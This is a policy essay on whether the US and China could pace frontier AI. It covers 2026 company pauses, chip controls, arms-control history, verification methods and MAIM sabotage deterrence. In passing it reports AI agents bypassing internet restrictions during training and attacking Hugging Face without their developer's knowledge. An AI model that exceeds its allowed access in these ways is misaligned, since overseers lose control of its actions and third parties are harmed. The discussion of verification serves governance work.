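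The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that removing safety rules to win the AI race does not make a country more secure. Leads in AI last only months, he argues, so a country that removes its safeguards loses lasting protection in exchange for a brief advantage. If its rivals do the same, they all end up less safe. He adds that clear rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty.

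One objection is that the American lead, though small, has lasted. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Alexander's comparison of SB 53 with the Colorado act also suggests that whether rules help an industry depends on the rules. Abiri's argument is strongest against removing safeguards that take little time, because a country that removes them accepts more danger and gains only days.

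### What companies did in 2026

The year's events offer some evidence about slowing alone, though from companies rather than countries. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, so it had in effect accepted the race argument for itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work anyway after the attack on Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training, OpenAI paused other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models. The companies were responding to specific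 failures, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether they would slow down merely because AI was advancing too fast.

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees at AI companies urged governments to pace the development of frontier AI. The letter shows that some of the people building AI would accept a slower pace, but it did not commit their employers to anything.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that nobody can enforce in court. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises these commitments but says the companies have not given evaluators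 the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

Competitors were less willing to copy measures that slowed them down. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic itself kept launching models for a time. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that were cheaper and better at programming. But *Skynet With A Press Office* also reports that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

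Tech Trenches uses the November launches to argue that the slowdown did Anthropic little harm. It also notes that on 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering that disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that Anthropic postponed something.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes American AI researchers as somewhat frightened by it, after months in which the United States had seemed to be extending its lead. But such a model takes months to prepare, so Moonshot can't have built it in response to the American pauses. Those pauses lasted only weeks, so any Chinese response might also be too small to measure.

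### Chinese developers in December

By December several Chinese developers were slowing down, mainly because they lacked chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not release it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot now releases major models about every six months. A person familiar with the company said the interval could grow to more than a year if Moonshot lost all its foreign compute.

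Large Chinese companies are better protected from American chip controls than smaller ones. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, though Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow. Smaller companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, make no profit and need new models to attract investors. Middlemen may still find them chips to rent in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

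Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would affect Chinese AI sooner, because they interfere with the post-training that produces intermediate releases. Limits on rented compute would greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, Chinese companies could lose help with both pretraining and post-training while American companies are deciding whether to slow down.

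These restrictions give the United States more room to slow down. But they also make the year a poor test of ChinaTalk's analysis, because a wider gap could be due to the restrictions just as easily as to any American slowdown.

The extra room may not last. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Its title puts the gain from the rule at six months, but at 3.25 months per halving of compute, the loss of a third of China's compute would add only about two months. The article also expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide each case separately.

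## What do arms-control agreements show about limits on AI?

If new chip rules give the United States a few extra months, it could use them to negotiate a slowdown that also binds China. Many people who make the race argument assume China would refuse such a deal or cheat on it. History partly supports them, because rivals have seldom limited their weapons and several of the limits they did accept have collapsed. But fear of cheating explains less of that history than one might expect.

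### Why rivals seldom limit their arms

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who both cut their forces could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will arm in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because states that want to prove their honesty can let in enough inspectors that neither side has to trust the other.

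As with dual-use technology, inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When the trade-off is severe, rival states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein went on obstructing inspectors. They needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and question staff in the office that had concealed his weapons. The same office ran his personal security at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed its own people in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

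Coe and Vaynman also use a mathematical model to show how much inspection a deal requires. In a simplified form that ignores the lower value of later gains, a state keeps its promise if:

[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the state would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

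Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of attempts if p is 10 per cent, and almost nine in ten if p is 20 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a technology that states can develop quickly needs closer inspection. If inspections that thorough would expose too much, a deal is possible only for the slower technology.

Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Iraq, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War. But they chose these cases themselves, and earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman's model also shows only when a deal is possible, and governments may not be looking for one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a bargain before the design of inspections matters. The two sides may also want different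 things from a bargain. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists three aims: reducing weapons, making war less likely, and gaining an advantage over the rival.

### Who goes first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The officials and scientists who had drafted the original version thought that inspectors could not reliably monitor nationally owned plants. If no country was allowed to own such a plant, the existence of one would prove a violation.

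The two sides disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted the controls to work before the United States destroyed its bombs, and he wanted no country to be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb, destroying all stocks within three months, and working out the controls separately. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

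Baruch wanted the Soviets to open their country and stop their own work while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm with no way to check that anyone else had. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and may never have meant to give it up.

Amodei's plan faces a similar difficulty, because he wants to extend the American lead with chip controls before asking China to slow down. An opinion article in The Brussels Times points out that an agreed slowdown would freeze the race while the United States is still ahead. China is adding electricity supply much faster, so it would be accepting a limit just as that advantage began to matter. The two countries might do better with small, simultaneous steps, such as each opening one data centre to inspectors, because neither would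 lose much if the other went no further.

### What navies could count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The first three accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in total tonnage, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. As Coe and Vaynman note, a battleship took years to build, so spies watching the shipyards had plenty of time to notice a violation.

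The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. These limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because it was militarily weak. The minister in charge of the navy feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The treaty reduced spending on battleships for more than a decade, but navies competed in ships it restricted less tightly. It didn't limit the number of cruisers under 10,000 tons, so the powers built many until a second treaty in 1930. Japan and Italy also built cruisers well over the permitted size. Spies could miss a few thousand extra tons, though the British Admiralty expected to notice any large excess. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and battleship building resumed without limits.

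A treaty that capped only pretraining would probably have a similar effect on AI. Developers already use most of their compute for later stages of training, and leaving those stages unrestricted would give them even more reason to do so.

### A factory gate in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet missiles launched from land with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites couldn't track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into America's most secret factories.

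In the second round the Americans asked for much less. Each side would watch one production plant. A sensor at the Soviet plant would detect whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but probably not enough to matter.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army but not weaken the country. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms-control agreements possible, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

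By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty, also complaining that the treaty had never bound China. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia, a year after invading Ukraine, suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons. Good inspections can therefore make a treaty possible, but they don't ensure that it lasts. Still, the INF Treaty lasted three decades, and people who want to pace AI are usually asking for a few years.

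### A weapon banned before armies relied on it

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particularly cruel weapons. The United States was developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army depended on them. The ban has no inspections, yet no army is known to have made blinding lasers part of its regular equipment.

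Governments gave up little by banning blinding laser weapons. They had other ways of disabling enemy soldiers, and the protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage people's eyes. The case therefore gives reason to hope that governments could ban one narrow and repellent use of AI, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It provides little evidence about a general slowdown, which would require governments and companies to give up far more.

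### What inspectors of AI could count

Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on assembling the bombs. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly, while bombs can be assembled quickly at almost any military base. For AI, the most advanced chips are like the material, because a few factories make them and the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them in buildings with conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment.

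Goldstein and Salib add that an agreement would need transparency only about the very best models. They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, which would give both countries the strongest AI at about the same time. Each country would still have to be confident that the other was not hiding a better model elsewhere.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors check 500 at random, and each chip keeps an accurate record of its work, the chance of missing all 1,000 is less than 1 per cent. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched a training run the developer had declared.

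Most large data centres belong to companies, so inspecting them should be less dangerous to national security. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors monitor civilian plants closely but gave them much weaker access to military bases, and Coe and Vaynman think this helped make the deal acceptable. But an AI data centre also contains model weights and customers' data, and armed forces may be among the customers. Inspectors would need a device, similar to the sensor of 1987, that could measure how much training was taking place without disclosing the model.

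Evaluators placed inside AI companies could learn more than any sensor could detect, including what staff plan to do next. But they would also learn the companies' methods, so neither country is likely to admit evaluators from the other. Each country could use its own evaluators and have them report to a neutral body, but the weapons inspections in Iraq would give both governments reason to worry that others were also reading the reports.

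### What they would miss

Inspectors could not reliably find a better algorithm, because it can be a few pages of code and a researcher can carry the idea in their head, though an employee might report it. Small training runs are also easy to hide. Chips that someone has already smuggled or bought through a front company are easy to hide too, because they would never appear on the register from which inspectors draw their sample.

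A small hidden stock of chips wouldn't ruin an agreement at once. A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take five years on 5,000. But that time would shrink as training methods improved. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, matching the original run's performance would take an eighth as much compute, and the 5,000 hidden chips could do it in seven and a half months. A limit on compute would therefore have to become stricter over time, unless the agreement also slowed research.

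The shift towards reinforcement learning also makes limits on AI training harder to verify. Much of that work consists of having a model attempt tasks many times, which looks from outside like answering customers' questions. An inspector who sees thousands of busy chips may not be able to tell whether a company is improving its model or selling access to it. Developers can also spread reinforcement learning over several data centres more easily than pretraining.

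The agreement could avoid this problem by limiting all large-scale computing. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the wars could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries for that. A cap on the total number of AI chips would be easier to check than a cap on training, but it would also limit how many people could use the models that already exist.

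A loose limit is easier to check than a strict one. Two hidden nuclear weapons hardly matter if a treaty allows each side 100, but they matter a great deal if it allows none. Pacing should therefore need less intrusive inspection than a halt. A strict approach might go as far as the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, which would require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

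### What is ready

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published by RAND in 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Using several at once would make up for the weaknesses of each. If three independent methods each caught a violation half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight. But Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

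| What an inspector wants to know | Method | State of the method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use | Usable now | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Where the chips are | Sales records, location software | Partly available | Misses hidden chips |
| What a company is developing | Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers | Beginning at some American companies | Exposes secrets and depends on access |
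| What the chips have computed | Records in the chip, attached monitors, repeated calculations | Mostly proposals and prototypes | The owner may tamper with them |

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from the time messages take to travel. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it is more useful for honest owners than for catching smugglers.

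Tampering is harder to prevent. Some AI chips can already produce a coded statement of what software they are running. But in October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers and could undermine the protections on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a government that wanted to cheat would have that, along with far more money.

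The two countries could therefore begin now by agreeing to declare large data centres and report their chips. An agreement that depended on knowing exactly what those chips had computed would need equipment that can withstand tampering by a hostile government, and Baker and colleagues leave developing that equipment to further research.

### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can restrain each other without a treaty. They expected that a country close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project. The rivals might start by spying, then corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek sole control of superintelligence. The three writers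 call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If MAIM works, it weakens the race argument. A country can't win by getting ahead, because its rival will stop it shortly before it succeeds, and a country that slows down can still stop one that doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the threat more stable by telling rivals what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

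Critics soon questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may not know when a project has become too dangerous. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that MAIM would need clearer red lines, drawn early enough for a rival to notice a breach and act.

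Sabotage may also achieve little. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company with copies of its model weights in several places could recover from the loss of one data centre. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds as long as nobody attacks, MAIM may require occasional attacks to keep the threat believable, and each attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

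A defender can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government cautious. But an accident like the one at Hugging Face would be more dangerous if governments expected sabotage. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre on their own, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to believe that nobody had sent them.

Wang now runs AI work at Meta. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in an essay published on 22 November 2026, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. MAIM would not reduce that danger if both countries came to tolerate each other's projects.

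### What diplomats have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Like the laser ban, this required governments to give up little, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make such decisions. It was also a joint statement, with no inspections.

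China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI came up again during trade consultations in September 2026. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue. They also promised to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

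The channel could help with the Hugging Face problem, since one government could quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident. It is less certain that the other would believe it. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

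Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Coverage of the summit describes no separate meeting of officials, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised dialogue.

Its results are vague. The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but it doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, and Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

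Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the announcement as a significant change for a president who had said that regulation would help China. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

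The United Nations has spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The talks take place under the CCW, the convention that produced the laser ban. On 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument but didn't agree that it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

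The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The laser ban passed under the same rule, but autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies already find them useful. Weapons with autonomous functions have appeared in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

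### Companies, customers and copies

Nuclear arms control dealt with weapons that governments ordered, owned and guarded. Private companies build frontier AI, and a government may not know what they have built. Even OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The US and Chinese governments would each need to inspect their own companies before they could honestly promise each other to keep within a limit. Outside evaluators and mandatory reports would help them do this, even if no treaty followed.

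AI also differs from missiles in its commercial value. The United States and the Soviet Union earned nothing from the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty, so disarmament saved money. Limits on AI would cost companies revenue and investors part of their investment, and both can lobby against an agreement or look for ways around it. But because companies want to keep selling to the public, a government could press developers to accept inspection by threatening to close its market to any that refused.

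The greatest difference between AI models and missiles is that models can be copied. Inspectors could watch workers crush a missile and know that it was gone. If a company deletes a model, nobody can prove that no copy remains, and an open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers. Governments can agree to retire an old weapon after decades of building it, as they did in 1987, but they would probably have to agree on a dangerous AI model before anyone trained it.
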